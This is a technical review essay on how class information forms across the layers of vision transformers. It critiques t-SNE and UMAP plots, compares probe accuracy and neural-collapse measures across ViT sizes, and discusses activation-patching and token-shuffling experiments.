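In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but objected that both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added tests of whether cells of the same type stay together. When they predicted a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot, the predictions were correct more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and less than 62% of the time for the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA plot.

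They agreed that the exact neighbours mostly change. Each method kept fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. But the new neighbours in the t-SNE and UMAP plots were usually of the same type, so the plots could still show cell types reliably.

The silhouette scores were much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. Bergam and colleagues consider such a difference an exaggeration. Lause and colleagues take it as a sign that distances computed from thousands of gene measurements are not very informative, and that it may be better for a plot not to preserve them. Both can be right, because the plots can make real cell types easier to see while making them look more distinct than they are.

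The two sides also disagree about whether the plots lose information about cell type. Chari and Pachter found that predictions from neighbours were consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data, while Lause and colleagues found them similar or better in two dimensions. The tests used different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10) and partly different datasets, which may explain the conflict.

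The cell-type labels also often come from clustering the same data that the plot shows. Common software builds one graph of near neighbours and uses it for both the clustering and the plot. Chari and Pachter point out that agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation. Lause and colleagues repeated their comparison on simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. This result answers the objection for their comparison, but not for every published plot.

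K-means clusters are computed from the transformer's features, so using them to colour a t-SNE plot of those features is circular. Colouring the plot by class avoids this problem because image labels usually come from people. A classifier has still learned the labels of its training images, so a plot of new images is a fairer test of whether its features separate the classes.

Both sides accept that the plots distort distances and that any finding needs checking in the original data, but they disagree about whether the plots are a good place to start. For someone studying class information, the reply seems stronger, because keeping a class together matters more than preserving exact distances. The elephant is still a useful warning against reading meaning into a cluster's shape or position. The wider debate continues, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*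 (2026) still calls the methods controversial, partly because they can exaggerate differences between clusters.

A user study provides some support for using t-SNE plots to find clusters. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, compared 12 methods on eight datasets. People were best at finding clusters and deciding which cluster a point belonged to with t-SNE and UMAP plots. Linear methods were better for judging which cluster was densest. But the researchers chose only datasets whose classes separated visibly with at least one method, so the study does not show whether people can recognise false clusters.

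### Classes need not be clusters

A class is a set of images that people have given the same name, and a cluster is a set of vectors that lie close together. A network can distinguish classes without forming a cluster for each, and it can form clusters that don't correspond to classes.

Suppose a layer places photographs of ships at sea in one cluster and ships in dry dock in another. The "ship" colour then appears in two places, which could look like poor class separation even though no other class overlaps with either cluster. Conversely, huskies and wolves could share one cluster and differ along a single direction that contributes little to the overall distance between them. Their colours would mix in the plot, but a linear probe could still separate the two classes.

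Colour can also suggest a division where there is no gap. If many points are spread evenly along a line, with the left half labelled "cat" and the right half "dog", they look like two groups in a coloured plot but one group without colour. The silhouette score doesn't show whether there is a gap. It is about 0.63 for this line, close to the 0.67 for the two well-separated pairs, because most points are much closer on average to their own half than to the other. Looking at the plot without colours first shows whether the clusters are visible without the labels.

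If the expected classes don't appear, the cause could be the data, the perplexity or the layout. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate these possibilities by examining the affinities before t-SNE places any dots. They treat the strongest affinities as links between points and calculate two measures:

- Precision is the share of a point's total link strength that goes to points of its own class.
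- Recall measures how well a class is connected. In its least strict form, it is 1 if one can get from any point of the class to any other by following links within the class.

If precision is low, the classes are already mixed before the layout begins, and we shouldn't expect the plot to separate them. If both measures are high but the plot splits a class, the layout caused the split. Van der Hoorn and colleagues found this in a UMAP plot of 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain. One class was fully connected but appeared in two pieces with another class between them. A second run with the same settings showed the class in one piece.

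At the common perplexity of 30, t-SNE broke several of the same dataset's eight classes into pieces. By the measures, a perplexity of about 606 suited the dataset as a whole, but one class became fully connected only at about 1,331. At higher values, some of the other classes moved too close together. No single perplexity suited every class, so the number of islands in one plot is not a reliable count of the groups in the data.

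The labels were the problem in another dataset, which contained 735 recordings of people's movements, each with 561 measurements and one of six activity labels. One activity was well separated, with 97% of its link strength inside its own class. Two others were mixed with each other, as were the remaining three. When van der Hoorn and colleagues replaced the six labels with three groups found by a clustering method, precision rose considerably.

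As with the huskies and wolves, a classifier might still be able to tell the six activities apart. Likewise, a layer whose plot shows only "animals" and "vehicles" may still contain enough information to separate every species.

### How published papers use the plots

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business to see how scientists interpret two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data. The most common use of these plots, in 65% of the papers, was to compare several clusters.

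Researchers often misread the plots. They interpreted the distance between clusters in plots that don't preserve it, and some labelled the axes or quadrants of nonlinear plots as if they had a fixed meaning. Most named their software, but papers often left out settings such as perplexity, so readers can't tell whether the researchers kept the defaults or chose the values that gave the clearest picture.

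Many researchers also used a plot as an informal test. If the known groups separated, they concluded that their measurements could distinguish those groups. Some ran statistical tests on the two-dimensional coordinates, although the reduction had already distorted the data. Calculating a silhouette score from t-SNE coordinates and presenting it as a property of the network would be a similar mistake.

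The review excluded computer science, and most of the 71 papers used PCA, so it doesn't show how often papers on vision transformers misread t-SNE. But a row of plots in which the classes gradually separate can easily serve as the same kind of informal test. To find out whether data can distinguish known groups, Cashman and colleagues suggest instead training a classifier on all the original dimensions, which for a transformer's layers means training a linear probe.

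## Class separation measured in the full feature space

Linear probes, nearest-neighbour tests and variance ratios use all 768 dimensions of a ViT-B/16 token, so their results don't depend on a two-dimensional layout and can be compared between layers. All three show that the class generally becomes easier to read with depth. The layers where this happens depend on the model's training, the token and the definition of separation.

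### Accuracy by layer

Raghu and colleagues fitted their ten-image probes to the pooled tokens of each layer in several models. They compared large vision transformers trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images, with models trained only on ImageNet. Even at the middle layers, probes on the JFT models were about 30 percentage points more accurate. Models trained on 3% of JFT had lower layers very similar to those of the model trained on the full dataset, but the higher layers needed much more data to become similar.

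The training method also affects class separation. In *Teaching Matters* (2023), Walmer, Suri and colleagues compared six ViT-B/16 models, each trained differently. They used k-means to divide the class tokens of 5,000 images from 50 classes into 50 clusters, then measured how pure the clusters were. A cluster of 80 zebras and 20 horses, for example, has a purity of 80%. Purity rose with depth in every model except BEiT, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images and uses its last layers for that task.

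They also measured k-NN accuracy on ImageNet with k = 20. The table gives each model's best result and the block where it occurred.

| Training | Best k-NN accuracy (%) | Block |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 83.79 | 12 |
| DINO | 76.06 | 12 |
| CLIP | 75.75 | 12 |
| MoCo v3 | 71.59 | 12 |
| Masked autoencoder | 45.19 | 12 |
| BEiT | 26.84 | 8 |

The model trained on labels had the highest final accuracy. Its accuracy and CLIP's rose sharply in the last few layers, but DINO and MoCo, which use neither labels nor captions, encoded more class information in the earlier layers. The masked autoencoder's class token scored far above chance, although it has no training loss of its own.

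By blocks 3 to 6, the best attention heads in all six models outlined the object about as well as those in any later block. In the label-trained model and CLIP, this happened well before the jump in k-NN accuracy. The order was the same in bViT, where attention located the object while the classifier's accuracy was still low.

When Walmer and colleagues averaged only the patch tokens inside an object's outline, cluster purity tended to peak around blocks 9 to 11, before the last block.

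### Patch averages and the class token

In the label-trained model, the average of the patch tokens formed pure clusters earlier than the class token did. In the other five models, the two formed similarly pure clusters over the first seven blocks, and the class token's clusters were purer at the end.

Lu and colleagues found a clearer reversal in CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has 24 blocks. At every layer, they fitted one ImageNet probe to the class token and another to the average of the patch tokens. The patch average did better in the middle layers, and the class token overtook it only in the last layers.

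This average excludes high-norm tokens and the tokens that would replace them if they were removed. Averaging also cancels much of what is specific to each patch, so the result doesn't mean that a typical single patch token reveals the class better than the class token does.

Still, the patch tokens together contained readable class information before the class token had as much. This fits earlier findings that a ViT-B/16 mostly carries its class token forward unchanged through the first half of the network, and that a single block can collect most of the information the class token needs. A probe on the class token measures when information reaches it, which can be well after the patch tokens acquired that information.

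### Four measures of neural collapse

Measures of neural collapse can show whether the classes continue to move apart after a probe classifies every image correctly and its accuracy can no longer rise. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* describes neural collapse as four changes in the last layer that appear when training continues after the network stops making errors on its training images.

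Let μ_c be the average vector of class c, μ the overall average, and m_c = μ_c − μ. There are K classes, and w_c is the class's row in the classification head. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, defines the first three measures so that each is zero at full collapse:

- NC1 = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B). The top is the average squared distance from an image's vector to its class mean, and the bottom is the average squared distance from the class means to the overall mean.
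- NC2 = the average of |cos(m_i, m_j) + 1/(K − 1)| over all pairs of classes. It measures how far the class means are from being evenly spread.
- NC3 = 1 minus the average of cos(w_c, m_c). It measures how far each row of the head points away from the mean of its class.

NC4 measures how closely the classifier's decisions match a simple rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

As a small example of NC1, suppose two cat images have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two dog images have the vectors (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the overall mean is (0, 0). Each image is at a squared distance of 1 from its class mean, and each class mean is at a squared distance of 9 from the overall mean, so NC1 is 1/9, or about 0.11. At full collapse, both cat images would be at (3, 0), both dog images would be at (−3, 0), and NC1 would be 0.

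If the second number changes from ±1 to ±10, NC1 rises to 100/9, or about 11, but the sign of the first number still identifies every image's class. A high NC1 therefore means that most of the variation between images is unrelated to their class, but a linear probe can still succeed.

Like the silhouette score, NC1 depends on variation that t-SNE plots don't show. In the earlier example with two cats and two dogs, adding 100 to every squared distance left the t-SNE plot unchanged but raised NC1 from 0.12 to 1.73.

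Under NC2, the K class means should point in directions spread as widely and evenly as possible. Three class means should be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. For 1,000 classes, the target cosine is about −0.001, so the means should be almost at right angles. They should also be equally long, which *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) checks by dividing the standard deviation of their lengths by the average length.

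A perfect arrangement of ImageNet's 1,000 class means needs at least 999 dimensions. ViT-L tokens have 1,024 dimensions, which is enough, but ViT-S tokens have only 384 and ViT-B tokens 768, so neither of those models can reach it.

NC3 comes closest to measuring whether a layer represents the class in the form the classifier uses. A good NC3 at some layer would mean that the class means already point along the rows of E. E can also rank the correct class first without a good NC3, because its row for that class doesn't have to point exactly at the class mean.

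Full collapse isn't necessary for good classification. Rupa mostly counted a network as collapsed only if its NC1 was below 0.01. In small networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, NC1 stayed above 0.076 for 600 passes over the data, although accuracy on the training images had been 100% since the tenth pass.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends its proofs to vision transformers that predict from a single token. The proofs establish collapse only for that token and do not constrain the other patch tokens, so they give no reason to expect the patch tokens of a class-token model to collapse.

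### Three phases of token similarity

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) combines these measures with probes in pretrained ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 models. ViT-S and ViT-B have 12 blocks each, and ViT-L has 24. The paper numbers blocks from 0, so layer 8 is the ninth block.

It describes three phases in the similarity between an image's patch tokens: a "cliff" at the start, a long "plateau" of low similarity and a "climb" near the end. Raw similarity is the average cosine over pairs of patch tokens. Centred similarity is the same average after subtracting the image's mean patch token from each one.

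The sharp drop in raw similarity comes from the position vectors, which the network adds before the first block. Adding them lowers the similarity from 0.540 to 0.210 in ViT-B and from 0.295 to 0.059 in ViT-L. Two patches of the same blue sky have nearly the same encoding until the network adds a different position vector to each. The position vectors are also longer relative to the average patch encoding in larger models, at 0.69 times its length in ViT-S, 1.20 times in ViT-B and 1.69 times in ViT-L.

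Krishna Kumar then multiplied the position vectors by different factors. Accuracy was near chance without them, highest near their normal strength and lower when they were much stronger. This confirms that the models need the position vectors. It doesn't establish that they need the drop in similarity itself, because removing the vectors also removes all information about where each patch belongs. The models were also trained with the vectors at normal strength, so a peak there is expected.

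The plateau is harder to interpret, because centred similarity would be close to zero in many situations besides the one the paper proposes, a working space in which the network extracts features. Subtracting the mean makes the 196 vectors sum to zero. If they are also equally long, their average cosine is exactly −1/195 (about −0.005), the lowest possible value, whatever they contain. ViT-L stays close to this minimum, at −0.004, from layer 0 to layer 8. Tokens that were nearly identical before centring could give the same result as tokens with nothing in common.

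Conversely, a few high-norm tokens that point the same way can raise centred similarity. Suppose 190 tokens have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, while six have length 10 and share a direction. The mean shifts towards the six, so centring gives the other 190 a shared component in the opposite direction. Centred similarity is then about 0.06, although the 190 ordinary tokens are as unrelated as before. This effect could occur in a real model. ViT-S's centred similarity jumps from 0.001 at layer 5 to 0.084 at layer 6, and plotting the token lengths would help show whether a few outliers are responsible.

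The reported plateau lasts 6 layers in ViT-S, 12 in ViT-B and 14 in ViT-L. ViT-B has only 12 layers, so a 12-layer plateau leaves none for a climb. These lengths depend on the cut-off for "near zero". A cut-off of 0.05 reproduces all three, but with a cut-off of 0.01 the plateaus last 6, 6 and 12 layers, half of each network.

The climb also depends on the version of the measure:

| Model | Layers | Raw similarity | Centred similarity |
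|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 8 to 11 | 0.247 to 0.517 | 0.048 to 0.012 |
| ViT-B | 8 to 11 | 0.254 to 0.686 | 0.011 to 0.005 |
| ViT-L | 18 to 23 | 0.252 to 0.481 | 0.058 to 0.111 |

In ViT-S and ViT-B, raw similarity rises while centred similarity falls. This would happen if the last blocks added much the same vector to every patch token of an image, since centring removes whatever the tokens share. The shared vector could contain the image's class, which would fit the finding that most patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 contain the class after the last block. It could also be the same for every image and contain no class information. Similarity within an image can't distinguish these two cases.

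### The same layer in a shorter and a longer network

The probes in the same study measure class information more directly. Krishna Kumar fitted a probe to the class token at every layer, then repeated the fitting with shuffled labels as a control. The control probes scored at most 0.20%, close to the chance level of 0.1%.

At layer 8, probe accuracy was 60.4% in ViT-B and 28.9% in ViT-L. ViT-L took about ten more layers to reach a similar level, which the paper describes as inefficient. But layer 8 is three quarters of the way through ViT-B and just over a third of the way through ViT-L, so the gap looks very different when the models are compared after the same share of their blocks.

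| Share of blocks completed | ViT-S (%) | ViT-B (%) | ViT-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 18.7 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| 1/2 | 29.0 | 32.9 | 39.8 |
| 3/4 | 45.9 | 60.4 | 52.8 |
| 11/12 | 71.3 | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| All | 78.8 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

ViT-L separates the classes less than ViT-B three-quarters of the way through the network, but more at the halfway point and at the end. It seems to spread a similar process over twice as many blocks. The extra depth may be an inefficient use of computing time, but these results aren't evidence that it disrupts class formation.

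The paper also ranks the models by how much probe accuracy rises from the first layer to the last, reporting increases of 34.1% for ViT-B and 29.5% for ViT-L. Its layer-by-layer results instead show increases of 81.9 percentage points for ViT-B and 83.4 for ViT-L, which reverses the order.

The original patches became harder to recover from the patch tokens as the class became easier to read from the class token. Krishna Kumar trained linear decoders to rebuild each patch's first encoding from its token at later layers. A score of 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means none. In ViT-B, the score fell from 0.785 at layer 0 to 0.104 at layer 8 and 0.054 at the end. In ViT-L, it was still 0.532 at layer 8 and ended at 0.143.

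Letting the decoder combine all 196 tokens raised ViT-L's final score by only 0.031, to 0.174. The paper calls this difference a sign of "chaotic diffusion" of information between patches. That seems too strong, since the difference is small and was already 0.022 at layer 0.

### Does the largest model end with worse geometry?

In ViT-B, the collapse measures change late. Between layers 8 and 10, NC2 improves from 0.732 to 0.464 and NC4 from 0.608 to 0.809. The class means therefore spread out over the same layers in which probe accuracy rises rapidly, from 60.4% to 81.3%.

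Krishna Kumar argues that ViT-L ends with worse geometry than ViT-B. The main comparison covers all four measures at the last layer. Higher values are better for both NC3 and NC4, because NC3 here measures alignment directly and the paper describes NC4 as a decision margin.

| Model | NC1 (lower is better) | NC2 (lower is better) | NC3 (higher is better) | NC4 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
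| ViT-S | 0.546 | 3.420 | 0.775 | 0.117 |
| ViT-B | 0.510 | 1.679 | 0.679 | 0.195 |
| ViT-L | 0.468 | 4.173 | 0.820 | 0.182 |

ViT-L has the least evenly spread class means (NC2), but its classes are the most compact relative to the distances between them (NC1), and its head is the best aligned with the class means (NC3). ViT-B has the most evenly spread means and the worst alignment. NC2 is therefore the main evidence against ViT-L.

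Even that result isn't stable across the paper's comparisons. A second one gives final NC2 values of 0.564 for ViT-S, 0.486 for ViT-B and 0.541 for ViT-L, which are clearly on a different scale and make ViT-S the worst on NC2. ViT-L also has the best NC4 here, at 0.876 against 0.808 for ViT-B. ViT-B leads on NC2 in both comparisons, but there is little support for the broader claim that the largest model ends with worse geometry. ViT-L also has the highest final probe accuracy, though its lead over ViT-B is small and the confidence intervals overlap.

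None of the three models is close to full collapse. If NC1 is the same ratio that Rupa uses, the variance within classes is still about half the variance between them.

The paper links good geometry to the network "bypassing" its class token. Its evidence is a centrality score, computed by following the attention weights from token to token, that measures how much of the attention ends up on the class token. In ViT-B this share falls from 0.502 to 0.004, slightly below the 0.005 each token would get if attention were split equally among all 197.

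A low score means that other tokens attend little to the class token, but it doesn't measure how much the class token collects from them. In the ViT-B/32 that Vilas and colleagues studied, the patch tokens acquired class information just as well without any attention between them and the class token. The patch tokens may therefore gain little from the class token in the late layers. The steep rise in the class token's probe accuracy in those layers suggests that it still gathers the information the classifier needs.

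### Paths through DINOv2

One can also follow the same images through the network and plot their paths. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* with the largest DINOv2 model, which has four registers. They used images from five ImageNet classes, 1,000 in total according to the main text but 1,000 per class according to the appendix.

Token vectors get longer with depth in this model, so each vector was first divided by its length, leaving only its direction. PCA then projected the directions from different layers into one shared space. Each image becomes a path in this space, with one point per layer.

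The paths curve into compact regions that depend on the class. DINOv2 learned its features without class labels, so these regions are not simply the result of training a classifier to separate the five classes. But Jacobs and colleagues don't report NC1 or a similar measure, so it is unclear how compact the regions are relative to the distances between them. Five classes are also much easier to separate than a thousand.

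They call the regions "attractors", meaning that later layers move nearby vectors towards them. To test stability, they added a small random vector at one layer and found that the path bent back towards its original course. This suggests that each image's path is stable against small disturbances, but it doesn't show that a class region would pull in an image from outside it.

Two further measurements compare register, patch and class tokens. The first is the angle between a token's directions at successive layers, and the second is the cosine between its direction at a given layer and its final direction. Registers turn least and approach their final direction first. Patch tokens approach theirs later and more gradually. The class token turns sharply near the end and settles only in the last phase.

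Every token must reach a cosine of 1 at the last layer, where its vector is compared with itself, so only the timing of its turn toward that final direction is informative. The class token turns late, which fits the CLIP result, in which it overtakes the patch average only in the last layers. But a turn can add any kind of information, so one would need probes on the same tokens to show that this one adds class information.

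The registers may appear to settle early partly because their change is measured by angle. Lappe and Giese found in the same model that a few very large dimensions make the longest register look almost identical across images. These dimensions could also make it look almost unchanged across layers. For example, if a register goes from (100, 10, 0) to (100, 0, 10), the cosine between the two vectors is 0.99, but without the first number they would be at right angles. Later blocks may still respond to such a change, so a useful check would be to measure the angles after the normalisation before attention, which shrinks the large dimensions.

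### One linear projection for all layers

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger recommend linear projections in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Distill, 2020). The Grand Tour is an animation that smoothly rotates high-dimensional data through many two-dimensional views. They argue that a picture of a changing network should change in proportion to the data. A linear projection does this, whereas t-SNE can move points a long way when the data have hardly changed.

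The reason is simple. If P is the projection matrix and a block adds the vector Δ to a token x, then

P(x + Δ) = Px + PΔ

When a block adds Δ to a token, the token's dot under a fixed linear projection P moves by PΔ from any starting position. If P keeps the first two of three numbers and a block adds (1, 2, 5), the dot moves by (1, 2). The axes also keep their meaning from layer to layer, so a cluster that moves or shrinks in the plot has done so in the directions shown, which is not guaranteed with separate t-SNE plots.

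Dividing each vector by its length, as Jacobs and colleagues did, partly removes this property. Adding (0, 1) turns (1, 0) by 45 degrees but turns (10, 0) by only about 6 degrees. Because token vectors get longer with depth, additions of equal size tend to look smaller in later layers.

Separation in a linear projection is more trustworthy than separation in a t-SNE plot. If a straight line in the projection separates the cats from the dogs, a corresponding hyperplane separates the original vectors in the full space, so a linear probe could separate those images too. PCA chooses its projection without using the labels. If someone does use the labels to choose a projection, the separation is weaker evidence, because with enough dimensions one can often find a projection that separates even random labels.

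Overlap in the plot, however, is only weak evidence that classes overlap in the full feature space. In the example above, two classes that differ only in the third number would lie on top of each other. Two axes are also too few to show 1,000 classes well, and PCA plots usually preserve close neighbours less well than t-SNE plots do, as in the tests on cell data.

The axes of a shared PCA also follow the largest variation across all the layers. If every token moves a long way between the first and last layers, that common movement can take up the main axes, so that smaller differences between classes barely show. Fitting the PCA to the last layer alone avoids this but favours the directions that vary most in that layer. An early layer could then look mixed because its class information lies along other directions. Applying the classification head to early layers can cause the same problem.

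## Whether the network uses the class information that can be read

A probe on a ViT-B/16's class token classifies more images correctly at each successive block, but later blocks may ignore the information the probe reads. Testing this requires changing the token partway through a run and checking the effect on the prediction. Two small experiments did this, and both found large gaps between what a probe can read and what the prediction depends on.

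### Shuffling class tokens between images

*Lab Note* compares two numbers at each layer of five pretrained models (ViT-B/16, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP). The first is the accuracy of a linear probe fitted to that layer's class token. The second comes from randomly shuffling the class tokens among a batch of 128 images at that layer, then running the remaining layers. Each image keeps its own patch tokens but usually gets the class token of an image from another class.

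Shuffling did no harm until the last layers, even though the probe's accuracy climbed gradually in all five models. If the network built up its answer step by step in the class token, shuffling should do more damage the later it happens, roughly in line with the probe's accuracy.

The note concludes that the network never uses the early class information in the class token. On this view, the network mainly works on the patch tokens until they can separate the classes no matter which class token they are paired with. Ghiasi and colleagues' experiment, which kept the class token away from the patches until the last block, also supports this view.

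It is probably too strong to say that the network never uses the early class information, because accuracy changes only when the top class changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class token at layer 6 contributes 1 to the final "cat" score and the patch tokens later contribute 5. If we replace it with a dog's class token, "cat" ends at 5 and "dog" at 1, so the prediction is still "cat" even though the network used both tokens. Comparing the logits before and after the shuffle would show this effect. But shuffling is a harder test than deleting the token, because the new token contains evidence for a wrong class. The models clearly don't need the early information, and they probably give it little weight.

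### Models that read other tokens too

In some of these models, shuffling might do no harm because the classifier has another source of class information. DeiT averages the predictions from its class token and a distillation token, which was trained to match a convolutional network's outputs. DINOv2's classifier uses both the class token and the average of the patch tokens.

The experiment therefore included runs with the other source switched off. In those runs, every model except CLIP had at least one version in which shuffling at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that the shuffle removes the information.

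In these runs, switching off DeiT's distillation token lowered accuracy only when the shuffle came late, while switching off DINOv2's patch average lowered it by roughly the same amount wherever the shuffle came. *Lab Note* suggests, without testing it, that the models differ because DeiT averages its two sources while DINOv2 joins them end to end.

CLIP is the exception because the classifier in this version reads only the average of the patch tokens. Shuffling CLIP's class tokens had little effect at any layer, including the last. The class token could influence the answer here only if patch tokens took information from it, so the result suggests that they take little that matters for the class. This fits the earlier finding that patch tokens in a ViT-B/32 acquire class information just as well when they can't attend to the class token. The result doesn't show how CLIP uses its class token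 in normal operation, where that token is the output.

### Layer 5 of ViT-B/16

The classification head picks the correct class from ViT-B/16's layer-5 class token for only about 10% of images, and a probe does better. However, class identifiability at this layer is already about 95%, so the token greatly narrows down the possible classes.

Shuffling the class tokens at layer 5 left the model's accuracy intact. None of the numbers that could be reported as the amount of class information at this layer (10%, 95% or the probe's accuracy) measures how much the prediction depends on that information.

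*Lab Note* is a short blog post that used a subset of ImageNet, so its curves need to be repeated on a larger scale. It also changes only the class token. The most detailed comparison for the patch tokens comes from a network that counts shapes.

### Activation patching on an image with two objects

Huang and Chang further trained an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 to count from 1 to 10. Their images contain black squares and rectangles aligned with the patch grid, so each square fills exactly one patch and each rectangle fills three. After 225 passes over the data, the network counted correctly on every training and test image.

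Their main example has a square, A, and a rectangle, B. Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and save every token at every layer. The network answers "2".
2. Erase B from the image and do the same. The network answers "1".
3. Run one of the two images again. At one chosen layer, overwrite a token with the saved token from the other run, taken from the same layer and position.
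4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and subtract the logit for "1" from the logit for "2".
5. Repeat this for every layer.

If a token copied from another image moves the network's answer towards the answer for that image, the token contains something that the later layers respond to. Huang and Chang tested three kinds of token, copying each in both directions.

| Token copied | Two-object run into one-object run | One-object run into two-object run |
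|---|---|---|
| Patches where B is or was | 1 becomes 2, in early layers | 2 becomes 1, in early layers |
| Object A | 1 becomes 2, in middle layers | 2 becomes 1, in middle layers |
| Class token | 1 becomes 2, in final layers | 2 becomes 1, in final layers |

The first row is expected because copying B's tokens at an early layer is almost the same as drawing or erasing B. The second row is more surprising because A looks the same in both images, so swapping its token at the input would change nothing. By the middle layers, A's token must have picked up information about B, and the network's answer depends on that information.

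Huang and Chang also fitted linear probes to predict the exact count from a single token. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on object tokens, although copying those tokens could change the answer. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the object tokens no longer had any effect. Probes on the class token predicted the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

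Their tentative explanation is that attention moves the count from the object tokens to the class token. In the middle layers, this transfer is still under way, so attention soon overwrites anything copied into the class token. The transfer is complete by the final layers.

### Why a weakly readable token can change the answer

If copying A's token turns "1" into "2", the token must differ between the two runs in a way that depends on B, so the information can be present despite the object tokens' poor probe scores. The probe's task was harder because it involved distinguishing ten counts, with only about 750 training images for tokens of 768 numbers. A signal such as "there is something else in the image" would be enough to change "1" to "2" but would be of little help in telling seven objects from eight.

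Images with more objects support this reading. One had a rectangle and two squares. When Huang and Chang erased both squares and copied in the rectangle's tokens from the full image, the answer rose from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), but never to 3. Adding the token of one square didn't help. When they instead erased the rectangle and copied in both squares' tokens, the answer rose from 2 to 3 at layers 6 to 9.

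In an image with four objects, the researchers erased everything except the rectangle. Copying in the rectangle's tokens gave an answer of 2, and copying in the tokens for the rectangle and one square gave 3 at layers 6 and 7. Copying in those for the rectangle and two squares never gave 4. The tokens therefore move the count in the right direction but don't reliably contain the total. A probe trained only to separate "1" from "2" would be a fairer comparison with the main example, and it might find the information much earlier.

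If the classifier reads only the class token, copying an object token at the very last layer can't affect the output. But in the four-object image, the effect had already disappeared by layer 9, when the class token could still attend to the objects in later layers. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since background tokens also contain the count by then and one outdated object token makes little difference to what the class token collects. Copying all the patch tokens at once would show whether they still matter as a group.

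Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern, but all in one trained network. Object tokens in an ordinary classifier could also behave differently, because a network that counts has to combine every shape to get the total, whereas a few patches of stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra.

The late role of the class token is better supported, because the shuffling experiment also found it in ordinary classifiers, using a different method. The gap between readable and used information also appears outside image models. In the small language-like models of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could estimate how deeply a bracket was nested (correlation 0.67), but removing that information did not lower accuracy on the harder tests.

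### Unnatural states and hidden backups

Both experiments create combinations of tokens that no real image produces. When A's token comes from the two-object run, it contains some information about B, but the patches where B should be are empty. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention put a network into states outside its natural range, where it may use pathways that are normally inactive. Changing the answer by copying A's token therefore shows that the network can respond to what the token contains, but is weaker evidence that the network normally counts this way.

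This objection matters less for the early layers in the shuffling experiment, where the mismatched class tokens had no visible effect. The bigger concern there is that the network may have corrected the mismatch.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes such repairs in language models. When researchers disable an attention head that normally supplies the answer, a backup head sometimes takes over. In one study the paper cites, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that added 10 to the correct logit would lower the logit by only 3, so the head would look much less important than it was.

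In a vision transformer, the patch tokens could act as a backup for the class token. The network might normally carry the information from layer 6 through to the output, but collect it again from the patches after a shuffle. So a shuffle that does no damage doesn't show whether the network normally uses the early information or ignores it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for experiments that block attention between tokens, so it mostly copies tokens instead. Copying doesn't fully avoid the problem, since later layers can also outweigh or overwrite a copied token.

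Testing one component at a time can also misjudge how much each one matters. Suppose a network answers "zebra" if either of two tokens contains stripes, and both do. Replacing one of them changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant, but replacing both changes the answer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by activation patching always includes such interactions. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2, these interactions hid some components and made others look too important. The interactions can grow as the original and the replacement get further apart, and they are negligible if the network behaves almost linearly between the two. Exchanging the class tokens of a cat and a truck is a large change, so it would help to try smaller changes and to replace tokens in groups.

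### Interventions on photographs

Several studies from 2026 intervene on networks that classify photographs, though none is a direct repeat of the counting experiment with object classes.

The closest is Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*. They used a set of bird images in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier learns to rely on the background. For each image, they made a second version with the same bird but without the misleading background. They then replaced all the background's patch tokens at one layer with those from the second version, and measured how much of the background's effect disappeared:

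W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score for the second version)

If the background raises the score from 5 to 8, and replacing its tokens lowers it to 5.3, then W is 2.7/3, or 0.9. In a ViT-B/16, W was high in the early layers, then fell and stayed low. The median drop came 57% of the way through the network, or around block 7 of 12. For images of cars with similar misleading clues, it came at 62%.

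This matches the counting network, in which object tokens lost their influence before the end. It also removes one doubt about that result, because Wang and Lu replaced all the clue's tokens together. The background still affected the prediction after block 7, so its influence must have moved to other tokens. In most cases (88.5% for birds and 82.9% for cars), the difference between the two runs had started to spread beyond the background before W collapsed.

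Information from the background may go to the class token. But if shuffling that token in this model also does no harm until the last layers, much of the background's influence must first pass through the patch tokens on the bird. Nobody has tested this on the same network, and background information may move through the layers differently from information about the object's class.

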